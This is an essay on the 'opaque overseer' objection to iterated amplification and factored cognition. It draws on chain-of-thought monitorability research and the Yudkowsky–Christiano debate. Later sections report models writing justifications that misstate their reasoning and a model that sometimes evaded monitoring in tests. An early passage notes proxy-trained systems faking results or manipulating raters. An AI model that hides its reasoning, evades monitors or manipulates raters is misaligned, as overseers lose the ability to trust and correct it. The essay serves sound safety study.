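# The opaque overseer objection: can amplified human judgment be trusted without being checked itself?

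## How human judgment is amplified

The opaque overseer objection is an argument in AI safety about who or what should judge the work of advanced AI systems. Developers already train AI systems partly on human judgments. People demonstrate a task or rate a system's output, and training pushes the system towards behaviour that people rate highly. Some researchers have proposed replacing the single human judge with a much larger structure in which many people or AI assistants each do a small part of the judging. According to the objection, nobody could check such a structure either, so anyone who distrusted the original AI system has similar grounds for distrusting its judge.

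In these discussions, an *overseer* is whoever or whatever assesses an AI system's outputs, whether to train the system or to approve its proposed actions. An overseer can be one person grading a chatbot's answer, a committee, or, in the proposals at issue here, a tree of a million short consultations.

### Why one judge may not be enough

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, sort tasks by what a human can contribute. A person can do some tasks, such as labelling a photograph, and a system can learn these by imitation. Other tasks are too hard for a person to do but easy to assess. For example, nearly anyone can see whether a robot has done a backflip, even though few people could control its joints to make it do one. The problem is tasks that a person can neither do nor assess, because the behaviour is too hard to follow or the flaw in an answer is too subtle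 to notice.

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives economic policy and the security of a large computer network as examples of tasks "beyond human scale". A system will learn very little about economic policy if it has to wait several years to see how the economy does. The usual alternative is to train it on a proxy, a quantity that is quick to measure and roughly tracks what people want, such as user-reported satisfaction. But a system that pursues reported satisfaction hard enough may fake good results or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

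Length alone can cause the same difficulty. A competent engineer may be able to understand every paragraph of a hundred-page engineering design but will still miss things with only an afternoon to review it.

### Splitting the question

*Amplification* means making a judge more capable by letting the judge pass subquestions to copies of themselves or to AI assistants. *Factored Cognition*, by the non-profit research group Ought, introduces the idea with a thought experiment. You have 15 minutes for a task, and you may hand up to 100 pieces of it to copies of yourself. Each copy also has 15 minutes, but works so fast that you get its answer at once. Your answer then draws on about 25 hours of thinking. If every copy can call on 100 copies of its own, the total is roughly 2,500 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work.

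*Factored cognition* is the more general idea of solving a problem by splitting it into small tasks, each done by a worker who sees little of the rest. Arithmetic is easy to split this way. In an example from Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a worker has to multiply 351 by 5019. The worker can give 300 × 5019 to one colleague and 51 × 5019 to another, then add the results. Neither colleague needs to know what their calculation is for.

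Judging a plan works the same way, though the questions are vaguer. Suppose a metro operator proposes to replace the signalling on one line over a weekend, and the overseer must say whether the plan is safe. A real review would involve far more questions, but two levels of subquestions are enough to show the pattern.

| Level | Question | Answer passed up |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Is the plan safe? | Not yet. The operator should test the radio in the tunnels first. |
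| 1 | Can trains run safely on Monday if the new signals fail? | Yes. Engineers can have the old signals back by 02:00, three hours before the first train. |
| 2 | Do the old signals stay in place all weekend? | Yes. |
| 2 | When is the latest moment to decide to go back to them? | 22:00 on Sunday. |
| 2 | How long does going back take? | Four hours. |
| 1 | Are the workers on the track safe from moving vehicles? | Doubtful. Their only warning comes through a radio that nobody has tried underground. |
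| 2 | Does anything move on the line during the works? | Yes, two maintenance vehicles. |
| 2 | How do workers learn that a vehicle is coming? | By radio. |
| 2 | Has anyone tested the radio in the tunnels? | The plan records no test. |

This took nine calls, or *nodes*, each of which is one worker answering one question. The person at the top read two short answers and never opened the plan. The worker who looked up how long it takes to restore the old signals read perhaps one page and didn't need to know that anyone was worried about safety. The order of the questions also matters, since nobody would think to ask about radio tests before learning that the workers depend on a radio.

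Combining the answers is partly arithmetic (22:00 plus four hours) and partly judgment, since somebody has to decide that an untested radio is reason enough to hold up the works. Christiano and colleagues give the example of comparing two designs for a public transit system, and they expect similar value judgments wherever a person weighs one subanswer against another.

Some documents are too big for any worker to read, so Ought uses pointers, which are references that stand in for documents inside a question. A worker can open a pointer to look at a small part of the document, or pass it unopened to someone else. With pointers and repeated splitting, many workers with 15 minutes each could in principle carry out any computation, for example by each performing one step of a simple computer program. It is much less clear whether they could find the right program for a hard question.

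With no limit on the number of calls, the process becomes *HCH*, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", an idealised tree in which a person answers questions with help from simulated copies of that person. The name includes itself because each copy has the same help. Paul Christiano, the researcher behind most of these ideas, uses HCH to define a person's considered judgment, meaning the answer they would give with as much help from copies of themselves as they cared to use. Nobody could build the unlimited tree, so actual proposals try to approximate it.

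### How large the tree gets

The metro example used two subquestions at the top and three below each. Suppose that every node asks ten, and that the tree goes down six levels below the top. The number of calls is then

1 + 10 + 10² + 10³ + 10⁴ + 10⁵ + 10⁶ = 1,111,111.

At ten minutes a call, this comes to about 185,000 hours. One person working 2,000 hours a year would need about 93 years to answer one question. Nine-tenths of the calls are on the bottom level, where the questions are smallest. Adding another level would multiply the total time by ten.

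No one proposes to run a slow amplified system for every output of an AI system. Instead, *distillation* trains one fast model to imitate the amplified system's answers. *Iterated amplification* alternates amplification and distillation, using the better model from each round to start the next.

### One round, step by step

In a round, as Christiano and colleagues describe it, a human expert, H, answers a question with a model, X, as an assistant. H thinks of a subquestion whose answer would help, and a copy of X answers it. H reads the answer and asks another subquestion. After a fixed number of subquestions, H writes an answer to the original question. Amplifyᴴ(X) denotes the combination of H and the several copies of X.

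A record of each session shows which subquestions H asked, what came back, and what H concluded. Since expert time is expensive, a second model learns from these records to predict H's decisions. It then stands in for H and, together with X, works through a much larger number of questions. Finally X trains on the resulting pairs of questions and answers. It learns to give in one step the answer that previously took H, or H's stand-in, and several copies of X. This improved X becomes the assistant in the next round. (In practice the steps run side by side, but the logic is the same.)

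Ajeya Cotra's summary of the scheme, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, contains a compact notation. If A[t] is the assistant after round t, then

A[t+1] = Distill(Amplify(H, A[t])).

In this way, a small amount of human work can stand in for 93 years of it. Let A[0] imitate the expert working alone, which is a tree of one node. A[1] imitates the expert with ten copies of A[0], a tree of 11 nodes, and A[2] imitates the expert with ten copies of A[1], a tree of 111. By the sixth round after A[0], the model imitates a tree of 1,111,111 nodes that nobody ever ran, and each training answer took at most one expert and ten calls to the current model. The model matches that tree exactly only if every imitation is perfect. Christiano and colleagues say more cautiously that, if all goes well, the final model "approximates" an exponentially large team of copies of the expert. They add that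 training discards the tree itself and that the model will generally reach its answers by a different route.

The two accounts start with assistants of different ability. In Cotra's illustration, the first assistant can already do a personal assistant's job nearly as well as a human. The expert has one copy find a time for the client's team meetings, another order lunch and a third balance the budget, and so makes better decisions than an unaided person could. In the 2018 paper, X starts out answering at random, so H at first answers easy questions without useful help. X learns from those answers, H can then answer slightly harder questions with its help, and both continue to improve in this way.

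Cotra compares the process to AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go. A neural network suggests promising moves, a slow search tries out many continuations and settles on a better move than the network would have chosen, and the network then trains to predict the search's choice. The search is the amplification, and the network is the distillation. An important difference is that the rules of Go determine who won, while no such rule determines whether a transit plan is good. In iterated amplification, the standard comes entirely from how a person picks the subquestions and combines the answers.

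In small early experiments, Christiano and colleagues trained models on five algorithmic puzzles, with a hand-written program in place of the human expert. One puzzle gave the model a fixed reshuffling of up to 64 items and asked where a given item would end up after k reshuffles. The program split this into two questions, first where the item is after k/2 reshuffles, and then where an item starting from that position ends up after another k/2. For odd k, it added a single reshuffle. On all five puzzles, the method learned nearly as fast as ordinary training on the correct answers. It consulted the program between 6,000 and 24,000 times, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of worked examples. The result is good evidence that the training loop can be stable, but Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments did not test whether people can split up real questions.

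Their experiments used the amplified system as a source of answers to copy, but the same system can also evaluate plans. Another model proposes a plan, the amplified overseer answers the top-level question "how good is this plan?", and its verdict becomes the reward in training. The authors expect many important applications to work this way, and this use is the most relevant to the word "overseer".

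### The argument for trusting the result

A more capable judge is of little use unless it is also well-intentioned. Cotra presents iterated amplification as a way out of a trade-off between capability and safety. Developers can let a system discover its own strategies and reward it for results, but it may then far outperform people while pursuing a goal slightly different from theirs. Or they can train it to imitate people closely, which is safer but leaves it no more capable than the people it imitates. Iterated amplification tries to keep the safety of imitation while changing whom the system imitates.

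The argument that this works is an induction. It starts with a person everyone concerned is willing to trust. The first assistant learns to do what that person would do, so it should share the person's intentions. Suppose some later assistant, A[t], is trying to help. Amplify(H, A[t]) is then a trusted person directing several helpful assistants, each on the kind of task it already handles well, and there seems to be no point at which a bad intention would enter. Distillation by narrow methods, which copy behaviour without adding any, should pass the good intentions on to A[t+1]. Each round adds capability and keeps the intent, and the same reasoning applies to the next round.

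Cotra lists three properties that the scheme seems to need. Distillation must preserve alignment, meaning that the fast model keeps the slow system's goals, and amplification must preserve alignment too. At least some people must also be able to keep improving their performance by delegating, without hitting a ceiling. She thinks all three are necessary but probably not sufficient, and at each step of the induction she writes that "we can hope" alignment carries over.

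Christiano and colleagues are fairly optimistic about the last of the three, because each round requires only a small improvement. The model has something to learn from as long as ten copies working together do a little better than one copy alone. The copies can work one after another, however slowly, and training has given them no goal other than solving the problem, so nobody has to manage competing interests. Human organisations face time pressure and competing interests, and they still often outperform individuals.

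Debate and recursive reward modelling extend human judgment by different means. Irving and colleagues describe debate as two AI systems taking turns making short statements for opposite answers, after which a human decides which of them said the most true and useful things. This relies on the assumption that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Recursive reward modelling grew out of work on learning a measure of success from a user's feedback, presented in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018). The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) describes the recursive version, in which agents that people have already trained help to evaluate the next agent on a harder task.

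Much of the tree's appeal is that people can check its parts. Ought's primer, also titled *Factored Cognition*, contrasts systems that developers train only on final results with systems built from steps that people can understand and supervise one by one. Every node in a factored tree does something that a person could do, in words that a person could read. Someone who doubts the verdict on the metro plan can go to the question about the radio, read the page the worker read, and see whether it records a test.

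## The objection, and what it means for an overseer to be opaque

Looking up the page about the radio settles one doubt about one node. The verdict on the metro plan also depends on the other answers, how people combined them, and questions nobody thought to ask. In a tree of 1,111,111 nodes, an auditor could make such checks for years without learning whether the verdict was right.

The opaque overseer objection builds on this difficulty. It has five premises:

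1. People trust the trained system because the amplified overseer approved it.
2. The overseer's approval is good evidence only if its reasoning is sound, well informed and well meant.
3. No unaided person can follow that reasoning as a whole.
4. Checking individual steps does not settle whether the whole is sound.
5. Whatever could check the whole is itself an amplified system or an AI.

Therefore, every level of oversight rests on something that nobody has checked.

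Suppose the metro operator doubts the tree that approved its plan and commissions another tree to audit the first. The audit is useful only if the auditing tree reasons well. But no unaided person can follow that tree's reasoning either, and spot checks on its nodes leave the same doubt. The operator could commission an audit of the audit, but it would have the same problem.

### Which premises are empirical

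Premise 1 is an empirical claim about why people would trust the system. Developers would probably also test the trained system directly and try to examine its inner workings, so the overseer's approval would be only one of their reasons for trusting it. That approval matters most on tasks whose results people cannot judge, because tests reveal least there. Researchers proposed amplification for these same tasks.

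Premise 2 is conceptual, because it concerns what makes an approval count as evidence. It requires the overseer's reasoning to be good, but doesn't require anyone to know how that reasoning goes. A thermometer gives good evidence of a fever to people who don't know how it works, as long as they have reason to think it's accurate. People could likewise have reason to think an overseer is accurate without following its reasoning, for example because its past verdicts turned out well.

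Premise 3 can be false even when a job is too large for one person, because some conclusions are hard to find but easy to follow. A thousand workers might search the metro plan for a flaw and report it in one sentence that any engineer can confirm in a minute. Whether a verdict has such a short justification is an empirical question, and the answer often depends on whether the verdict is favorable. One flaw may be enough to show that the plan is unsafe, but showing that it is safe requires ruling out every serious flaw, which a person can't check at a glance.

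Premise 4 is partly conceptual. Correct steps guarantee a correct whole only if the rules for combining them preserve correctness, as they do in a computer-checked proof. The metro tree has no such rules. All nine answers could be accurate and the plan could still be dangerous, because nobody asked whether the works would cut the power to the tunnel ventilation. How often this happens and how often an auditor would notice a bad step on reading it are empirical questions. Auditors can't rely on spot checks to find a rare error. If one node in 1,111,111 contains a fatal mistake, an auditor who checks 1,000 nodes at random has about one chance in 1,100 of even opening it.

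Premise 5 is an empirical claim about which checkers exist, although a loose definition of "amplified system" can make it trivially true. If the term covers anyone with help, it includes an engineer with a calculator and a colleague to consult, and few people worry about trusting such an engineer. On a narrower definition, the premise leaves out checks that need very little judgment, such as the operator trying the radio in the tunnel to see whether it works. But such tests come too late for some questions and don't exist for others.

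Even if all five premises are true, they show only that something remains unchecked. Showing that nobody should trust the overseer requires the further assumption that reasoning deserves trust only if somebody has followed it from beginning to end. Whether that assumption is reasonable depends partly on what makes the reasoning hard to follow.

### Four kinds of opacity

Philosophers of science have worked on this problem since computers began to produce results that no scientist could retrace. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person does not then know every element of the process that is relevant to knowing its result. The process is *essentially* opaque to that person if the person's nature makes it impossible for them to know every such element.

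By this definition, even the nine-node metro tree is opaque to the person at the top, who saw only two answers. The opacity is not essential, because that person could read the other six answers in a few minutes. Almost any delegation makes a process opaque in the weaker sense, so it is more useful to ask how opaque a process is and why. *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* (San Pedro, 2020) likewise argues that opacity comes in degrees. Four conditions can make an overseer opaque.

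**The record may be too large to read.** At one minute per answer, reading all 1,111,111 answers in the larger tree would take about 18,500 hours, or just over nine years of full-time work. With one more level of subquestions, it would take more than 90 years. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, an essay on Humphreys's work, distinguishes being unable to survey the steps of a process in practice from being unable to do so in principle. The limit here is practical, and it affects human and AI trees equally. Humphreys's definition covers only relevant elements, so a reader can skip steps that don't matter. But someone has to decide which steps are relevant, and in a tree this size that would probably be another node.

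**The record may be readable step by step while nobody understands the whole.** An auditor could spend nine years reading it, agree with every answer, and still be unable to explain why the plan is safe. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who describes a similar problem with a computer powerful enough to follow every molecule in a glass of water. Its output would be "a mountain of computer tape" in which nobody could recognise turbulence or temperature. More reading time would not help, because the reader lacks a description at the right level. A tree with only human workers can have the same problem. Critics have called such a tree a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", an office where the clerks all do their part without understanding the business.

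**The written steps may not reflect the reasoning that produced the answers.** Suppose a worker has to find out whether the old signals stay in place all weekend. The worker decides the answer is yes because plans of this sort usually keep the old signals, then looks for a supporting page and writes "yes, see page 14". The record is short and clear, but it misdescribes how the worker reached the answer. People do this too, sometimes without knowing it, because many processes in our own brains are inaccessible to us even when we can track their inputs and outputs (Crooked Timber, 2026). A purely human tree can therefore have the same problem, although its auditors have a lifetime's experience of how people rationalise.

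**A node may be a trained network whose workings nobody knows.** If a language model answers the question about the signals, its developers can inspect every number inside it and still be unable to explain how those numbers turned a page of the plan into a "yes". This condition arises only with AI nodes. Nobody can fully explain a human brain either, but people know a good deal about human motives and typical mistakes. A review of Humphreys's earlier book *Extending Ourselves* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews lists the lack of an explicit algorithm linking inputs to outputs as one source of opacity, alongside computation too fast to follow. *Explaining Epistemic Opacity* (Alvarado, 2021) argues that some opacity in machine learning does not come from the limitations of the person looking. If he is right, a cleverer or more patient auditor would not necessarily see more.

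An all-human tree is therefore subject to the first three conditions but not the last, until distillation replaces it with a network. The all-human tree is mainly useful as a thought experiment that shows how much of the objection would remain if developers understood their networks perfectly. Even then, auditors could face an unreadable record, or a readable one that no person could understand as a whole.

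### How far written reasoning reflects what drives an answer

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this text a *chain of thought*, and developers use it as one way to monitor what a model is doing. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended further research and investment in the method while acknowledging that it misses some misbehaviour. They warned that it may be fragile, so developers should consider how their decisions affect it. An auditor who opens a node in a tree of AI nodes would mostly read this kind of text.

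A model's chain of thought may not accurately report how the model reached its answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains that the usual test of a chain of thought is whether it ends in the right answer, and a model can reach the right answer without following the steps it wrote down. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how language models reason, collects cases in which the written steps differed from the model's actual reasoning. Some models changed their answers when researchers reordered the options in a multiple-choice question, then wrote a logical-sounding justification that didn't mention the order. Other models corrected a mistake internally but left it in the text.

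Researchers often test faithfulness by slipping a hint into a question and seeing whether the model mentions it. This can overstate how often models are unfaithful, because a hint may influence the written steps without the model naming it. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed this in work that the Brazilian magazine Exame described in *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed the hint test were rated faithful by other measures.

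The difficulty of the question also makes a large difference. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied when a model settles on an answer and when its text reveals this. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to predict the final answer from the part of the reasoning written so far. They also had a second language model judge from the text alone whether the first had reached an answer. On a test that mostly requires recall, the probe could often predict the answer near the beginning of the reasoning, long before the second model could tell that the first had reached one. The first model kept writing what looked like deliberation after it had effectively decided.

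On graduate-level science questions, the text matched the internal activity much more closely than on the recall questions. Boppana and colleagues measured the gap between how quickly the probe and the reader improved as the reasoning went on, where a gap near zero means they improved at about the same rate. For the model DeepSeek-R1, the gap was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For a second model, GPT-OSS, the difference was smaller but in the same direction, with gaps of 0.435 and 0.227. The models also backtracked or reconsidered in writing almost only in responses where the probe detected a large internal shift.

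This is awkward for factored cognition, which deliberately gives each node an easy question. A capable model may answer such a question immediately and then write steps that played no part in the answer. This does little harm when an auditor can look up the answer, as with the radio test. It is more worrying for short judgments with nothing to look up, such as whether an untested radio is reason enough to delay the works.

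Written reasoning gets its best results on hard questions. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) scored five models' reasoning on *legibility*, whether a person can follow it, and *coverage*, whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same answer. They used difficult problems that the models had solved correctly, and a language model did the scoring. Average legibility ranged from about 97% to almost 100%, and coverage from about 95% to 99%. The scores fell, as they should, when the researchers garbled the text or removed steps.

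But a text can have perfect coverage even if the model reached its answer in a different way. Emmons and colleagues distinguish coverage from faithfulness, which they say nobody can measure directly because nobody can fully interpret a model's internal computation as reasoning. They did not test models that were trying to deceive the reader.

An auditor who can open only a few nodes would at least want to open the ones that mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether readers can find the important steps in a chain of thought. They measured a step's importance by its *advantage*,

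A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s),

where s is the text so far and a is the next step. V is the model's chance of arriving at a particular answer if it continues from s, and Q is that chance once the step is in place. To estimate these chances, the researchers had the model continue from each point 50 times and counted how often it gave the same final answer as before.

In one geometry problem, the model's solution included two similarly worded steps that raised the possibility of an error. The first changed nothing, but the second uncovered a sign error in the position of one point and raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to 94%. Language models used as judges identified the important steps better than a simple baseline, but fell well short of the best score that the noise in the measurements would allow. Training a model for this task helped a good deal with solutions that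 ended in a wrong answer and much less with correct ones. The experiments used fairly small models and mostly mathematical problems, so the numbers may not carry over to larger systems. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that an auditor can tell which steps to check just by reading them.

More recent evidence suggests that written reasoning may become less informative as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which accompanied the release of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, reports that Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. In tests that pushed it to evade monitoring, it sometimes succeeded.

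OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from such adversarial tests, and that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate safety restrictions overall. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour. Fewer flags could mean that the monitor missed more, but the company's other alignment tests also favour Astra. OpenAI still concludes that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought.

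In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured how well models reason without writing anything down and how well they can control what they do write. Models that were better at predicting text after their initial training did more reasoning without writing it down, and some architectural changes had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase models' control over what they write. The researchers call both measures imperfect but expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as developers scale them up.

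One such change in architecture has already caused a dispute. *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem*, an article in Understanding AI, explains that OpenAI now lets its models think for longer before they produce each token (roughly a word or part of a word). This appears to make them more capable, but more of the work may happen where nobody can read it. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies following its example and taking the technique further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning steps.

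The trend may be reversible. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its output. They tried it on three models whose written reasoning had become less useful to monitors, and the reasoning became more useful in all three. The training also made the reasoning more relevant to the final answer in models that hadn't been degraded. The reward depends on how well the reasoning predicts the output, so it doesn't guarantee a full account of how the model produced that output.

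More text can even make a monitor worse. Exame reports on a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which one OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, looked for violations in records of what GPT-6 Astra had done. It missed 19% of the records that contained a violation, and 51% when it could also read GPT-6 Astra's full written reasoning. OpenAI's technical documentation doesn't give the number of records or explain why the monitor did worse, so the result is hard to generalise from. But it is directly relevant to amplified overseers, in which AI nodes would routinely read one another's explanations.

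### Whether opacity alone defeats trust

If people could reasonably trust only what somebody had followed from beginning to end, they would have to give up much of modern science. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) makes this point with a particle physics paper that had 99 authors. The physicists wanted to measure how often a beam of light produces a certain short-lived particle. Preparing the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data perhaps another 50. Five regional groups then divided up the photographs, measured 300,000 interesting events and found 47 of the kind they were looking for.

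No one person could have done the experiment. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. The experimentalists couldn't have made the theoretical revisions that their results might require, and most of the theorists couldn't have run the experiment. Neither group knew how to build the equipment.

Hardwig describes the general pattern in a way that closely resembles a factored tree. Let m, n, o and p be claims:

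- A knows that m.
- B knows that n.
- C knows that A knows m, and that if m is true, so is o.
- D knows that B knows n, that C knows o, and that if n and o are both true, so is p.

D accepts p without having seen the evidence for m or n. Hardwig thinks it is acceptable to say either that D knows p "vicariously" or that the group knows p although no single member does. The alternative is to deny that science which depends on such cooperation produces knowledge. Later philosophers have developed the idea. *Believing on Trust* (Kappel 2014), for example, proposes a way for belief based on trust to count as justified and even as knowledge.

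Hardwig also considers something very like premise 5. A patient who doubts a cardiologist can ask other doctors about the cardiologist, but has then "only extended and refined" their reliance on experts. Hardwig doesn't see this as a reason to stop relying on experts, because someone who insisted on judging every question personally would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. He does require the chain of trust to end with somebody who has the evidence. A factored tree can meet that condition, since a worker at the bottom reads the relevant page of the plan.

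So opacity alone does not rule out trust. A defender of amplification can argue that people already reasonably rely on collaborations that nobody can follow in full, and that an amplified overseer is another of these.

The comparison leaves out much of what makes physicists trustworthy. Their field has a long track record, in which later experiments have confirmed some results and corrected others. Physicists also have independent rivals. William Bugg, one of the 99 authors, expected another group to obtain considerably better results with a different technique within three years. Rivals don't check everything, and Hardwig notes that scientists repeat an experiment only if it is important and something about it seems "fishy". But an author who makes a mistake or invents data knows that somebody with separate equipment and different interests may find out.

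Motives also matter. Hardwig allows a layperson to reject an expert's opinion on the grounds that the expert is biased or lying. Among peers, he says, bias and bad faith matter less, because other experts can test the arguments themselves. An amplified overseer may have no human peers to test its arguments on the questions where people need it most. If its nodes are AI systems, their motives are also in doubt.

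Developers could build a track record for an overseer by asking it many questions whose answers they will learn later, such as whether the radio works in the tunnels, and recording how often it is right. A good record would be evidence that it judges similar questions well. It would be weaker evidence about questions that nobody can ever check, especially if the overseer could tell which answers people would check.

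Developers could also set up a rival tree, but it would be hard to make it independent. If both trees consist of copies of one model, they may agree because they make the same mistakes. According to Exame, the AI Security Institute raised a similar concern about its monitoring test, that models from the same family may have similar blind spots. Different models or different groups of people would make better rivals, provided they had not learned their methods and assumptions from the same source.

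The two cases also differ in how the parts of the argument fit together. In Hardwig's example, D must know that n and o establish p, and must have good reason to think that B and C know what they claim to know. The 99 physicists worked on this by having a few of them draft the paper, then meeting as a team to argue about how they had analysed the data and how to present the results. The workers in a factored tree don't meet, and each sees only a small part of the argument.

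## Whether well-intentioned parts make a trustworthy whole

The induction behind iterated amplification relies on the assumption that if every worker in the metro tree is honest and careful and wants to keep passengers safe, the tree as a whole will be well-intentioned too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, challenged this step in a long critique in March 2018, and Paul Christiano answered it point by point.

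Yudkowsky began with a claim he expected Christiano to accept: all the parts of a system can be *aligned*, meaning that they are trying to do what people want, without the whole system being aligned. Some further assumption has to connect the parts to the whole, and Yudkowsky could not work out which one Christiano had in mind.

### From the Chinese Room to the bureaucracy

His argument borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher John Searle. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rulebook. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The person looks up the shapes, copies out the shapes the rules prescribe, and passes them back. The people outside conclude that the room contains a Chinese speaker. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle's narrow conclusion is that programming a computer may make it appear to understand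 language but doesn't produce real understanding. He also drew a broader conclusion, that minds must come from biological processes and computers can at best simulate them.

The systems reply is a well-known answer to the Chinese room argument. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* summarises it as the charge that the example makes us focus on the wrong agent. The person is only one component of the room, which as a whole might understand Chinese even though the person doesn't.

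Yudkowsky takes this side and applies the example to alignment. If the room can understand Chinese when the person inside doesn't, then the person's alignment could also fail to carry over to the room. The person may love dumplings and hate tripe, but they can't get the room to order dumplings, because they don't know which shapes are about food.

This works whether or not the room understands Chinese. Searle accepts that the room's answers would pass for those of a Chinese speaker, and those answers determine which meal is ordered. Even someone who thinks the room understands nothing should agree that the person's tastes have no effect on what arrives.

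Yudkowsky had earlier pressed Christiano to say what a large amplified system would look like before training compressed it into one model. Christiano described people who each live for one day and pass around one another's phone numbers, none of whom understands the whole system. Yudkowsky named this arrangement the "Chinese Room Bureaucracy". By Yudkowsky's account, Christiano found the name amusing and perhaps not unfair.

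The clearest counterexample to the claim that aligned parts make an aligned whole uses a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that reads and writes one symbol at a time and can run any program. Suppose kind, conscientious people operate it by hand, each carrying out one rule. The machine still does whatever its program specifies, whether that is drawing up a hospital rota or planning a robbery. Letting the workers write a different symbol when their conscience requires it doesn't help much, because a person who sees only a 1 on a strip of paper can't tell when that is. Yudkowsky's key premise is that a worker's good intentions can guide only the work that the worker understands.

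A system made of parts that understand nothing won't necessarily turn out badly. In a later discussion of factored cognition, one commenter gave the immune system as an encouraging example, since its cells defend the body without understanding anything. But the immune system works well because evolution favoured animals whose defences worked. If the workers' intentions don't make an amplified overseer good, it also needs some other process that does.

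Yudkowsky makes a related point about the comparison with AlphaGo, where the rules of Go keep the whole process aimed at winning. He imagines a different Go program, a network whose moves get somewhat better the longer it runs. Developers train a second network to jump straight to the state that the first reaches after 100 passes, run it for another 200 passes from there, and train again. The result may not keep trying to win, even though the original did. If the original stops improving after a while, further passes add nothing, and without an outside score the developers can't tell better play from worse.

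Amplification can't do better than letting a person think for as long as they like, so it helps only if that person would become very wise given enough time. Christiano accepted this limit but didn't regard it as a serious objection, because he expects people to converge on good enough answers eventually, even if each of them has only a short time to think.

### One-day workers and Hessian-free optimization

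Christiano had challenged Yudkowsky to name a task the scheme could not manage. Yudkowsky chose Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks. It accounts for how the slope of the error changes in every direction, but doesn't compute the full table of those changes, called the Hessian. For a network with a million adjustable numbers, that table would have a trillion entries.

The workers in Yudkowsky's test case are copies of one intelligent agent who knows arithmetic but little other mathematics. Each copy works for at most a day, in which it can get as far as understanding algebra. Yudkowsky asks how a group of such workers could ever invent Hessian-free optimization.

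Yudkowsky picked Hessian-free optimization as the example because it is hard to explain by metaphor. A worker who doesn't know calculus can partly understand second derivatives by thinking of acceleration. Yudkowsky knows of no comparable metaphor that would let such a worker use Hessian-free optimization in an engineering design. Even if there is one, a worker who doesn't know calculus would be very unlikely to think of it.

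In this example, the group may be unable to invent Hessian-free optimization, in which case the overseer will lack the understanding it needs to judge a system that uses such methods. Or the group may succeed because each worker carries out one instruction of a program that none of them understands. The workers are then operating a Turing machine again. They can't tell whether the group is using the method for good or ill, so their good intentions don't affect how it is used.

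Workers were limited to one day because training requires a great many examples of a person's work, and developers couldn't collect enough if each took a month. Yudkowsky also understood that a realistic version would start with workers less capable than an average person. He wasn't sure that any number of people with an IQ of 90, each living for one day, would ever invent the wheel, but he thought that a civilisation of long-lived Paul Christianos "could do nice things". His objection is therefore strongest against a tree of brief, narrow calls, and weaker when the workers have the time and ability to understand what the group is doing.

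### Christiano's reply

Christiano denied that he was relying on the principle Yudkowsky had refuted, that a system is aligned because its parts are. In his view, misalignment comes from particular kinds of *optimization*, which here means searching through many possibilities for the ones that score best on some measure. His plan is to build weak agents that do no harmful optimization internally, combine them in a way that adds capability without adding harmful optimization, and repeat the process.

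Christiano therefore has to show that no step introduces a search for outcomes people would reject, not that every worker's goodness reaches the top of the tree. A thousand clerks adding up columns of figures may not know what the figures are for, but their work doesn't involve searching for ways to get around anyone. The Turing machine is dangerous because its program could contain any search at all, and Christiano wants to combine the workers in a way that keeps dangerous searches out.

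Christiano conceded that aligned workers can still carry out unaligned optimization, which would leave the scheme with the problem it started with. In a later exchange, a commenter accused him of assuming that harmful pressures were absent, when even ordinary employers have to deal with employees whose interests differ from theirs. He replied that he had been stating a goal. He added that evolutionary history has shaped human employees' interests, so delegation between people starts with a lot of pressure towards misalignment. He also listed pressures that might arise in his own scheme, including workers' deliberate searches for good solutions and the spread of messages that happen to be persuasive.

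Christiano says the disagreement is about how far people can decompose cognitive work. He doesn't think calculus is a real obstacle, because workers can divide up anything that people can write down formally. He sees intuition as a quick way to reach conclusions that formal steps would reach slowly. A group could even hold a theory that no member holds. If the theory is that reality is the only thing satisfying conditions A and B, one worker can represent A and another can represent B.

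Another participant in these discussions doubted that science can be divided up so neatly. A scientist might need a week to absorb what others have found, so if each scientist works for only a week, nobody makes any progress. Christiano's answer was to spread the accumulated knowledge over many workers so that no one has to absorb it all. He didn't mind if this was very slow, since only the distilled model would need to be fast. He said it was an open question whether this would work at all.

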